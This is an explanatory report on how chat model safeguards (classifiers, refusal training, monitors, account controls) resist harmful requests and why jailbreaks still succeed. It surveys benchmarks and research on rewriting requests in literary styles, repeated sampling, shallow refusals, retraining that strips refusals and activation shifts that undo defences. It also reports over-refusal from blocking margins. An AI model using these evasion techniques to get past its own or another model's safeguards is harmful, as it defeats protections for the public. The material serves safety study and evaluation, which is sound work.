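# How far safety guardrails in frontier chat models resist harmful requests, and why the protection is partial

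## What safeguards a chat model has

A chat model is a computer program that answers written requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's GPT models (used in ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their developers add safeguards, also called guardrails, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as working instructions for a weapon. Commercial models refuse most plainly harmful requests, but people who keep trying have got past the safeguards of many of them. The GAO, which audits for the US Congress, concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to such misuse.

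It is fair to say that a model of this kind has "some measure of resistance", but the phrase has no agreed technical meaning. Measuring resistance means specifying the kind of attacker, the kind of harmful help they want and the product they are using, then finding how much effort they need to get that help. A bored teenager with a free account will find the same product much harder to break than a paid team of specialists will.

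### How a model learns to refuse

Developers make a chat model in two stages. They first train a large neural network to predict how passages from books, web pages and programs continue. After each guess, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next guess slightly better. In learning to predict well, the network absorbs much of what the text is about, including chemistry and how past break-ins to computer networks worked. Developers can leave some of this material out. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes early evidence that removing certain harmful sources keeps a model from learning dangerous skills, though the institute does not yet know how precisely the method works in practice.

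A network that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so in the second stage developers train it further, using example answers and scores for the answers it produces. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. OpenAI also trains its models to write out their working in a "chain of thought" before they answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, this reasoning helps the models follow the company's rules. A model may also refuse only part of a request, giving the harmless part of an answer and leaving out the rest. OpenAI's main safety score measures whether the response stays within the company's policy.

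Refusal training changes what a model tends to do with its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques cheaply remove the refusals from these models.

### Model, API and app

The model is the weights together with the software that runs them. Few people outside the company have direct access to a commercial model. Most people use an app, such as ChatGPT or the Claude website, where the developer controls the account, the interface and the standing instructions sent with each message. Businesses pay to use the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive answers. If a travel agency runs its help desk this way, the model's developer does not know who the agency's customers are. OpenAI lets such businesses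 attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one abusive customer without cutting off the rest.

Safeguards depend on the product as well as the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable and Mythos still shared one underlying model in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Safeguards can also differ between an app and an API. One of OpenAI's monitors pauses a task when the model appears to be acting without authorisation. A ChatGPT user may then be able to review the action and continue, but over the API the task stops, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

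Interpreting test results requires distinguishing between these safeguards. For instance, the jailbreak scores in the Astra system card come from the main model without the extra safeguards that OpenAI runs in production. They show how well the model resists jailbreaks by itself, whereas ChatGPT customers always use it with those extra safeguards.

### Two requests on their way through a product

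Suppose one new user asks a chat model for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Another pastes in the code of a company's web server and asks where an intruder could get in. Anthropic lists ransomware among its prohibited cyber uses, which help attackers far more than defenders. The server question is harder to classify, because security staff ask it every day and an attacker would ask it in the same words. Anthropic counts it as "low-risk dual use" if other tools could find the same flaws. Dual use means that the help can serve good or bad ends. The stages below combine what OpenAI and Anthropic have published. The order and details of the stages vary by product.

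The first safeguard applies to the account, where a company can refuse a person or organisation altogether or decide which version of the product they get. OpenAI requires people who want its advanced cybersecurity help to verify their identity or apply through their organisation, and it restricts access from places it considers high-risk. It sets tighter limits for users it knows or believes are under 18. It also trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it has assessed as higher risk. The company knows little about a new account, so the would-be extortionist gets in. If the person with the server code belongs to a verified security team, later stages will allow more, though OpenAI still monitors such users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

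Next, an input classifier checks the message. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI system, that screens inputs, outputs or the model's internal signals for harmful content. It can stop a request before the main model answers. When this happens on Fable 5, the user sees a notice and a less capable model takes over the request, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Users can turn off this automatic switch. The conversation then pauses when a request is stopped, and they can edit the message and try again.

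The classifiers should block a plain request for ransomware. They may also block the server question, because Anthropic set them to catch a band of requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a "safety margin". Blocking some harmless requests near the line lowers the chance of missing a harmful one, but it also causes over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a legitimate request.

Requests that pass the classifiers go to the main model, which is trained to refuse harmful ones. It can decline, answer in part or ask a question, and the user sees only ordinary text in the conversation. A well-trained model will usually decline an outright request for ransomware, even in a product that has no classifiers. With the server code, it might ask what the person intends to do. In tests of Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Fable, Anthropic noticed that it raised concerns about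 the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation than previous models had. But the model has to rely on what the person tells it. Anthropic observes that in professional hacking work, legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and on whose authority, and the model can seldom confirm either from a typed conversation.

While the model writes, an output classifier checks the answer. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. A second model then compares the answers in those conversations with a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. For some higher-risk uses, another check monitors activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it computes. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while a separate check decides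 whether to let it resume. Someone who has disguised the request for ransomware well enough to reach this point can still be blocked here, because working code is usually harder to disguise than a question.

The last safeguard is review after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, and logs each time a staff member looks at the data. At OpenAI, accounts that cross a risk threshold can go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The first sign a user notices may be stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for verified access, the loss of certain capabilities, a suspension or a ban. Review cannot take back an answer the user already has, but it can detect misuse that no single message reveals. For example, a question about one server looks like maintenance until the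 same user asks it about forty unrelated companies.

Engineers call combining several imperfect safeguards "defence in depth". According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers are adopting this approach to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails.

Users do not always learn that a safeguard has acted. Fable 5 launched with a hidden limit on its use for AI research, which Anthropic withdrew within about a day amid a backlash, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's help pages now openly list a narrow set of AI development tasks among the blocked topics. Hidden limits are a problem for testers as well as customers, because a tester who gets a vague answer cannot tell whether a safeguard weakened it or the model lacked the information.

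### Which harms get the most protection

Developers put most of their effort into safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a ranking of model safeguards by the research non-profit FAR.AI, covers the same range of threats. All of these harms have a severe worst case. Developers also consider uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with other available sources, so a model that only repeats what is in a library book provides no uplift.

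A developer may block many legitimate biology questions to get this protection. Anthropic's assessments indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so the company launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. It relaxed the block in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why dangerous requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research in which scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. A person with bad intentions can present a dangerous task as this kind of research.

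Other harms get less attention. The GAO counts deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) and help with self-harm as harmful content, and OpenAI tests its models on self-harm, violence and sexual content. Yet the two-step monitor on GPT-6 Astra covers only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Fable 5 do not cover fraud, scams or cryptocurrency theft, though separate classifiers catch some of what they leave out. Where no dedicated classifier is running, protection depends more on the model's own refusals.

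In models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute often found it much easier to get harmful help on subjects other than biological weapons. A monitor built for one subject may not work for another, and the institute adds that a harm may be easier to block without obstructing ordinary customers when few legitimate requests resemble it. Protection against scams is lighter than protection against nerve agent attacks, although scams are far more common.

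### Jailbreaks and the people who look for them

A jailbreak is an input written to get harmful help that the safeguards would otherwise block. If someone asks directly for ransomware and gets it, that isn't a jailbreak, because the safeguards never covered that request. Publications define the term differently. OpenAI's system card uses it for prompts that defeat a model's refusal training, and FAR.AI uses it for any technique that gets past the safeguards, including filters and monitors. Two reports of "a jailbreak" may therefore differ in whether one layer failed or all of them did. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and each study sets its own threshold for "most".

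A red team is a group that tests safeguards by acting as attackers, usually with permission. Companies have their own red teams and hire outside ones, and the UK institute does similar work for a government. Red teams often see more than a customer could. The outside firms that tested GPT-6 Astra used a special connection that gave them feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, and much of OpenAI's internal testing drew on the model's chain of thought and the company's unpublished safeguard policies. Such access makes weaknesses easier to find, so the same attack may take longer for someone without it.

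Attacks used to test a model's safeguards may be static, meaning fixed in advance, or adaptive, meaning they change in response to the model's answers. For one static test, OpenAI had attacking programs write prompts designed to get past the safeguards of GPT models, then tried them on several models. Such a test is easy to repeat, and every model gets the same prompts. But developers can train models against known attacks, so OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program that it had kept out of training.

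In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises its approach in response to the model's answers. In OpenAI's version, the attacker is a program that converses with the model over several turns. It gets a limited number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. In both kinds of test, a grader, either a person or a program, decides whether an answer counts as harmful help.

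Rewording a request after a refusal is a crude adaptive attack. When a chat model refuses a request for ransomware, it is refusing one wording, sent from one account to one version of one product. The user can reword the request in a minute or switch to a rival product, so the first refusal may not predict the result of the next attempt.

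## Why a model trained to refuse is not thereby robustly safe

Testers can easily measure how often a model refuses by sending it a few hundred harmful requests and counting the refusals. The best current models score close to 100%. But an attacker isn't limited to the requests in the test set, so their chance of success depends on the model's worst answer, which may be much worse than its usual one.

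### An average and a worst case

Let x stand for everything a user sends, whether that is one message or a series of conversations. A model can answer the same input differently on different occasions, so each x has a probability r(x) that the model refuses and a probability h(x) that it gives harmful help. To measure refusal, testers collect n typical harmful requests, x₁ to xₙ, and take the average:

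refusal rate = [r(x₁) + r(x₂) + … + r(xₙ)] / n

Robust safety is a claim about the worst input. Write A for the set of inputs within a particular attacker's reach, given their skill, time, money and access. The model is robustly safe against that attacker if

the maximum of h(x), over every x in A, is at most ε

where ε is a very small probability that the evaluator sets in advance. A specialist team can search through far more inputs than a casual user, so a model may be robustly safe against the user and not against the team.

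A model can have a nearly perfect average refusal rate and still have a high maximum h. Suppose that every answer is either a refusal or harmful help, so that h = 1 − r, and that an attacker can word a request for ransomware in 10,000 ways. The model always refuses 9,999 of them and answers the last one nine times out of ten. Its average refusal rate is 99.991%, but the maximum of h is 0.9. A tester who picks 360 wordings at random has about a 96% chance of missing the one that works. An attacker who tries one wording a minute will probably find it within a week, and can then reuse it or post it online.

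Measuring a refusal rate and showing robust safety require different evidence. If a model complies with none of 360 requests, the tester can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 0.8% of further requests of the same kind. That limit does not apply to other kinds of requests, which attackers look for. Even a thousand failed jailbreaks only make a claim of robust safety more believable, because a single successful one would disprove it.

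### The same refusal rate, very different resistance

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this difference in July 2026 for *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking. They assembled 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Before trying any jailbreak, they sent each request ten times to four companies' flagship models, imitating a person who repeats a question until the model answers it. A request counted as a failure if any of the ten answers gave relevant and usable harmful content.

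Claude Fable 5 failed on none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol on one, Gemini 3.1 Pro on one and Grok 4.5 on 15. All 17 failures came from the half of the set that asked for technical details without giving a reason. No model complied when a request made its harmful purpose plain.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro thus had identical scores, with 359 requests out of 360 successfully resisted. Yet when the testers added jailbreaks, they found more than 200 universal ones for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer who compared the two products by their refusal rates would have seen no difference between them. (The attacks were all static, so an adaptive attacker might still find one.)

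These scores measure whole products, not refusal training alone. Anthropic's service blocked every request to Fable 5 before the model could answer, so Fable's perfect score can't be used to judge how well the model itself refuses. Google's service blocked nearly all the biology requests this way and almost nothing else. It blocked none of the 216 requests on cyber, explosives, and radiological and nuclear threats before they reached the model, and Gemini complied with only one of them, so most of those refusals probably came from the model itself. A random search through combinations of known techniques then found universal jailbreaks in all three of those fields and in chemistry, but none in biology. Where Gemini relied mainly on its own training, it refused nearly all undisguised requests but had little protection against disguised ones.

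The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. OpenAI's service blocked few chemistry or explosives requests in advance, but the testers still found no universal jailbreak in either field. The model itself may have refused, or a later check may have blocked its answers.

Timm and colleagues also asked each model to label the plain requests as harmful or safe, counting a blocked or refused reply as "harmful". Gemini got all 360 right, so its weakness was not a failure to identify the requests as harmful.

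### What a change of style does

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested how much refusals depend on wording. They took harmful tasks from an existing safety test and had a language model rewrite them in literary, philosophical or bureaucratic styles while keeping the harmful aim. They sent the originals and the rewrites to 31 frontier models, with one message per attempt.

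The models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of the original requests and to about 55% of the rewrites. The least effective rewriting style drew unsafe answers 36.8% of the time and the most effective about 65%. Anthropic's models did best, giving unsafe answers to 16.7% of the rewrites, roughly 14 percentage points more than on the originals. OpenAI's models gave unsafe answers to around 42%. Models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had the largest increase, 72.5 points.

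The program that wrote the rewrites did not receive the target models' answers, so an attacker who learned from each refusal could probably succeed more often. But the benchmark defines success broadly. Three language models voted on each answer, and they could count it as unsafe if it engaged positively with an unsafe request, even without the working detail that FAR.AI requires. The tasks also include defamation and bad advice about elections. The 55% figure therefore does not mean that half the rewrites obtained instructions for a weapon. The comparison between originals and rewrites is still sound because the same graders applied the same rules to both.

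MLCommons, an association of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks, has given this kind of difference a name. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define it as

resilience gap = safe rate on plain requests − safe rate under jailbreak attack

where the safe rate is the share of answers that do not break the benchmark's rules. They tested 39 text models with published weights, without naming them. The average safe rate fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a gap of almost 20 points. Every model scored lower under attack, and 35 of the 39 dropped at least one grade on a five-grade scale. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* gives a larger gap, about 25 points, for five models that accept images as well as text.

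On a sample of answers to attacks, the grader in this draft version of the benchmark passed 17.1% of the answers that broke the rules and flagged 29.7% of those that did not. Goel and colleagues consider the signal stable enough for grading but say the grader is not accurate enough for a finished benchmark. A gap of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

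The resilience gap is also a difference between two averages, so it can understate what an attacker can do. If nine of a benchmark's ten attacks achieve nothing and the tenth works on 60% of requests, the safe rate falls by only six points, but an attacker who knows which attack works will use it every time. In the MLCommons tests, a few tactics caused much of the drop in the safe rate, and the weakest had almost no effect.

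### Why refusal training generalises imperfectly

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations of why refusal training can fail, and researchers still rely on them. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write an input that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text implausibly. The model then sometimes answers the harmful request. To check that the conflict was responsible, Wei et al. reversed the instructions in one of their attacks, and the harmful answers disappeared.

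Their second explanation is "mismatched generalisation". A model learns to read from a huge variety of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller and more uniform set of examples. It can therefore understand and answer requests in forms not covered by its refusal training. The restyled requests in the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* exploit this mismatch and also create competing objectives by giving the model an elaborate analytical task.

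Wei and colleagues tested attacks based on these ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They began with 32 requests adapted from the developers' red-teaming, which had already informed the models' safety training. The attacks got on-topic answers to all 32, and to over 96% of all the requests they tried. Those models are long out of date, but the argument about scale still matters. A larger model can understand more kinds of text, so the mismatch may grow unless refusal training expands with it. More computing power also doesn't resolve a conflict between training objectives.

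Patching individual weaknesses has the same problem. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination. Training against each known technique therefore doesn't cover every combination, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of techniques.

#### Refusals that depend on the first few words

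Another explanation is based on how a model writes its answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. When they sent harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, 96.1% of its answers opened with one of two stock phrases of refusal.

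The researchers then gave harmful requests to the original version of the model, which had no refusal training, and it gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they started its reply with the opening words of a refusal, the figure fell to as low as 2.1%. For Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model trained only to continue text can already complete a typical refusal once it has the opening words, so refusal training can produce a very high refusal rate by teaching the model little more than how to begin one.

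To see whether training had in fact taken this shortcut, the researchers compared each refusal-trained model, p, with its original, q. They gave both the same harmful request and the same partly written harmful answer. At each position k they calculated how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(k) = Σ p(v) · log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over every possible next token v

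D(k) is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. By the middle of a harmful answer, the trained model predicted much the same words as a model that had never learned to refuse. As the harmful opening got longer, the rate at which the trained models continued with harmful content rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

The training process makes this outcome likely. People who write example answers rarely begin to help with a crime and then stop halfway. Later in training, the model is scored on answers it writes itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely corrects what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a related mathematical argument. After a refusal has begun, the rest is easy to predict, so the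 later tokens change the weights only slightly, and most of the learning happens at the start of the answer.

It is uncertain how far this applies to today's commercial models, because Qi and colleagues ran their experiments on small models with published weights. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, is more cautious. It accepts that the evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models and settings, but denies that this shows safety as a whole to be a filter attached to the end of an otherwise unchanged model.

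*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's activations become easier to detect as a harmful answer gets longer. The activations therefore contain the information needed to stop, even while the model continues writing the answer.

#### Refusals that later training undoes

Developers and their customers often train a finished model further to improve it at a particular task. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) examined models with published weights that had been given extra training in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards they did so for 60% to 95%, although nobody was attacking them and the extra training was harmless in itself.

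The models' written reasoning shows part of what went wrong. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the user had not said so. Reasoning like this appeared in 20–60% of the harmful cases, depending on the model, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The models could still recognise harmful requests, answering correctly 95–99% of the time when Yong and Bach asked them directly whether the requests were unsafe.

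The grading was fairly strict, since an answer could count as harmful from level 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. The change was still large, but preventing it took little data. Adding as few as 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to one model's training brought its refusal rate above 95% without making it worse at mathematics. Rerunning an ordinary refusal test after the extra training would also have caught the problem.

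Deliberate retraining can quickly remove a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six small updates to the weights, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. A developer that lets customers retrain its model therefore has to consider the retraining data as well as the questions people ask.

### What newer training changes

#### Reasoning about the rules

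One response is to train the model to reason about its safety policy before it answers, a method called deliberative alignment. A model that works out what the user would gain from an answer is more likely to recognize a harmful request presented in an unfamiliar way. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared this method with ordinary instruction training on two small models, under an adaptive attack lasting several turns, and found that it made the attack less successful but did not stop it. The attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that obtained help, fell from 88% to 68% on Llama 3.2 1B and from 68% to 18% on the larger Qwen 2.5 7B.

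More reasoning does not always make a model safer. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found refusal rates of at least 99.6% when there was no attack. Under disturbance, its measure of lost alignment rose with the amount of reasoning, reaching 20.8% at a reasoning length of 2,048 and 33.1% at 4,096. FAR.AI's testers believe that longer reasoning generally makes commercial models safer, because it gives the model, or a monitor reading its reasoning, more chances to detect a trick. Both could be right, since extra reasoning may help a model that has learned to use it for checking the rules, but give other models more chances to find reasons to comply.

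Published results continue to improve. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that held four well-known automated attacks to an average success rate of 1.33% on 300 harmful tasks. The rate was about five percentage points higher for the best competing method it names. This is strong evidence that the method resists those four attacks, but weaker evidence that it would resist a new attack designed to defeat it.

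#### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI has also changed what its safety training rewards. Older refusal training taught a model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes *safe-completion* training, which scores the answer instead. The model loses points for unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gains points for being useful within the policy's limits, so a partial answer to a borderline request can score well.

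OpenAI compared GPT-5, trained in this way, with its earlier model o3. GPT-5 was safer on dual-use requests and considerably more helpful, and its remaining mistakes were less severe. Less severe mistakes reduce the harm when an attack succeeds, but they don't show that attacks are harder to carry out. An attacker can still get a dangerous answer by making it look harmless to the model.

#### Making the model ignore the disguise

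Consistency training addresses mismatched generalisation more directly. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) paired plain harmful requests with disguised versions of them. The model is much more likely to refuse the plain version, and the training aims to make it treat the disguised one the same way.

The researchers compared two versions of the method. In output training, the model learns to give the disguised request the same written response that it gave to the plain one. In activation training, it learns to reach the same internal state just before it starts to respond. The training reduces this quantity:

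loss = Σ ‖ new activations on the disguised request − old activations on the plain request ‖²

The sum covers all the model's layers and the last few tokens before the response. These tokens come from the fixed chat format, so they are the same for both requests, even though the user's words can differ completely. The training acts before the model begins to reason, so it does not depend on a chain of thought that an attacker might manipulate.

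Shah and colleagues tested both the static and adaptive versions of the attack on five reasoning models with published weights. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which each version succeeded, with static first and adaptive second.

| Model | No added defence | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 94 | 0.0 / 1 | 4.5 / 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 100 | 18.4 / 30 | 0.0 / 0 |
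| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 100 | 51.0 / 36 | 2.4 / 14 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 73.5 / 88 | 14.3 / 57 | 11.2 / 33 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 97 | 0.0 / 15.3 | 1.0 / 0 |

With no added defence, GPT-OSS-20B looks fairly resistant to the static attacks, which succeeded on 12.2% of requests, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 94%. This attacker was another language model, trained separately against each target and given 40 attempts at each request. The difference therefore comes partly from repeated attempts and partly from learning, and real attackers have both advantages.

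Activation training did well against both kinds of attack on most of the models, but on Gemma the adaptive attacker succeeded with a third of the requests. The adaptive attacker also succeeded with 15.3% of requests on Phi-4-reasoning with output training, which had looked perfect until then.

In one case, static attacks that the researchers had already written succeeded more often than their trained adaptive attacker. Qwen3-1.7B with output training gave way to 51.0% of the static attacks, but to the adaptive attacker on only 36% of requests. An adaptive result is therefore only a lower limit on what the best attack could achieve, even where the table shows zero.

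The defence also made the models somewhat less capable. Activation training lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by about three to eight points; GPT-OSS-20B fell from 83.1% to 75.2%. The researchers say neither version can give complete security. They did not test attackers with direct access to the weights, and they do not know whether the protection survives further training.

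Attackers who have a model's weights may be able to remove the new defence. In the two Qwen models, much of it amounted to a single consistent shift in the activations. Adding that shift to an untreated model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from a treated one made it comply again. The evidence from the other three models was less clear. This may not matter for a commercial product, because its users cannot access the activations, but anyone who downloads an open model can.

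Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found similarly mixed results when they applied three other training methods to three small models. They wanted refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components, that leave the model's general ability intact, and that developers can correct with small, targeted changes. No method met all three goals, and they advise against relying on any of them where security is critical.

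### Where refusal and safety come apart

The example with 10,000 wordings assumed that a model either refuses or gives harmful help. Real models also respond in other ways, and some of those responses score well on one measure and badly on the other.

A model that refuses every request is robustly safe but useless, so a claim of robust safety means little without evidence that the model still does its legitimate work. Shah and colleagues tested the same methods against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model is processing for someone else. On one set of tests with Phi-4-reasoning, output training cut the attack success rate from 56.7% to 13.6%, slightly better than activation training's 16.5%. But output training also cut the model's accuracy on the ordinary tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%, while activation training only reduced it to 66.8%.

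The opposite case is a model that never refuses but lacks dangerous knowledge. If a user asks it how to make a nerve agent, it produces nonsense, however the request is worded. Developers who remove hazardous material from training data are trying to get some of this protection. The protection is lost if the model obtains the missing knowledge, which it may do by searching the web or reading a document the user supplies.

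A model may also fail to help because it cannot understand a disguised request. Wei and colleagues recorded such results as "unclear", separately from refusals. MLCommons warns that a confused model can score better under attack than a model that understands the question. In its tests, nearly every attack tactic made at least one model's answers safer on average. A developer should not count confusion as resistance, because a more capable successor may understand the request and answer it.

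Safe partial answers are harder to grade. If someone asks how to make an explosive, a model might explain why certain chemicals are dangerous to store together, without giving quantities or steps. A test that looks for refusals would record a failure because the model did not refuse, but FAR.AI's human labellers would call the answer safe. They are told to ignore the opening words and judge the content, so an apology followed by a working method counts as a jailbreak, while "Sure, here's how" followed by nothing usable does not. FAR.AI's automatic graders similarly use a checklist for each request that separates harmful information from harmless information on the same subject, and they give no credit for the harmless part.

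Grading answers one at a time also misses attacks spread over several conversations. If three harmless-looking answers combine into a method for causing harm, the model has given harmful help, because everything that person sent counts as one request.

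## What an attack success rate counts and what it hides

Most tests of safeguards report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or harmful requests on which an attack obtains harmful help. The same results can give different rates depending on which of the two a study counts. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests ten times and gets ten harmful answers. The rate per attempt is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. The rate per request is also 1% if all ten answers came from a single request, but it is 10% if they came from ten different requests.

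Many studies count a request as successful if at least one of N tries succeeds. The success rate therefore rises with N, and the same model may have a rate of 1% with one try and 40% with 50. FAR.AI's test of 360 plain requests measured success this way, with N = 10.

### How repeated tries add up

If every try has the same chance p of success, and no try affects another, then

chance of at least one success in N tries = 1 − (1 − p)^N

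because (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N tries fail. For p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one try, 9.6% with 10, 63.4% with 100 and 99.3% with 500.

That calculation holds for a single request. Results for a whole set are harder to predict, because some requests succeed within a few attempts and others may never succeed. The table shows the share of requests that succeed at least once for three imaginary models, all of which give harmful help on 1% of attempts on average.

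| How the successes are spread | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request works 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| Half work 2% of the time, half never | 1% | 9.1% | 43.4% | 50.0% |
| One in 100 always works, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who tries each request once would find the three models equally resistant. After 500 tries, the first has almost no protection left, while the third has one gap that its developer could find and close. If tries are independent, putting the average rate into the formula gives the highest possible any-success rate, and the actual rate is lower whenever the success rate varies between requests.

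Tries may also affect one another. An adaptive attacker learns from refusals, so later tries can be more likely to succeed. But if the company suspends the account after the twentieth suspicious message, the attacker doesn't get to make the remaining 480 tries.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested the effect of repeating harmful requests without any jailbreak. They sent 50 requests, in their original wording, to the small model Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave no harmful answers when asked once. They then sent each request 100 times, with the default randomness setting of a common program for running such models. An automatic grader that looks for specific and convincing content found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. One of the researchers also read the answers and informally estimated the figure at about 42%.

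The two results are compatible. If every request worked about 0.7% of the time, 100 tries at each request would succeed at least once for about half of them, yet a tester who tried all 50 once would have about a 70% chance of seeing no successes. The single-try test was too small to reliably detect a rate that low.

#### Modelling the differences between requests

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, proposes a mathematical model of repeated sampling in which each request has its own "barrier", E. A try succeeds with probability e^(−E), so a higher barrier means a harder request. In simplified form,

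share of requests still unbroken after N tries = average over all requests of (1 − e^(−E))^N

The barriers follow a bell curve with one average and one spread for each AI model. (The full version has five parameters, which separate a request's basic difficulty from its sensitivity to small changes.) Biroli fitted it to five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 100 variants of each request, and found that it could predict the results for 10,000 variants.

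For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average barrier was 4.40 and the standard deviation was 1.76. A typical request therefore worked on about 1.2% of tries, one that was a standard deviation easier on about 7%, and one that was a standard deviation harder on only 0.2%. The easy requests pull the average rate up to about 5%. If every request had worked 5% of the time, 100 tries would have broken 99% of them. With the fitted spread, the formula gives about 23% of requests broken after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and more than 99% after 10,000. How resistant the model looks therefore depends heavily on how many tries the tester makes.

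These percentages describe the shape of the curve better than the real danger. Biroli disturbed the model's internal numerical representations of words, which customers of a commercial product cannot access. Biroli also chose the strength of the disturbance so that a typical request would work 1–5% of the time.

The shape still matters when extrapolating from a short test. Earlier researchers had described the share of unbroken requests as a power law, meaning it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of tries grows tenfold. Biroli finds that this factor grows as the number of tries increases. A developer who fits a power law to a few hundred tries would therefore overestimate how many requests remain unbroken after 10,000.

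No barrier in this model is infinite, so every request will eventually work if it is repeated. A finite test cannot confirm this, because a request that works once in a million tries will usually fail all 10,000 tries in a test, just like one that never works.

### Setting a budget

An attack's budget is the limit on the messages, computing, money or hours of work the attacker may use. Published studies often give each attack the budget its inventors chose, then compare the final success rates.

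*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every attack the same limit of B messages to the target model for each harmful request. The attack stops at the first answer that the grader counts as harmful, and the study reports the share of requests that get such an answer within the limit. The researchers limit messages rather than computing power because every attack has to send messages and anyone can count them. Companies also limit how many messages a customer may send, and they can suspend an account after a long run of suspicious ones.

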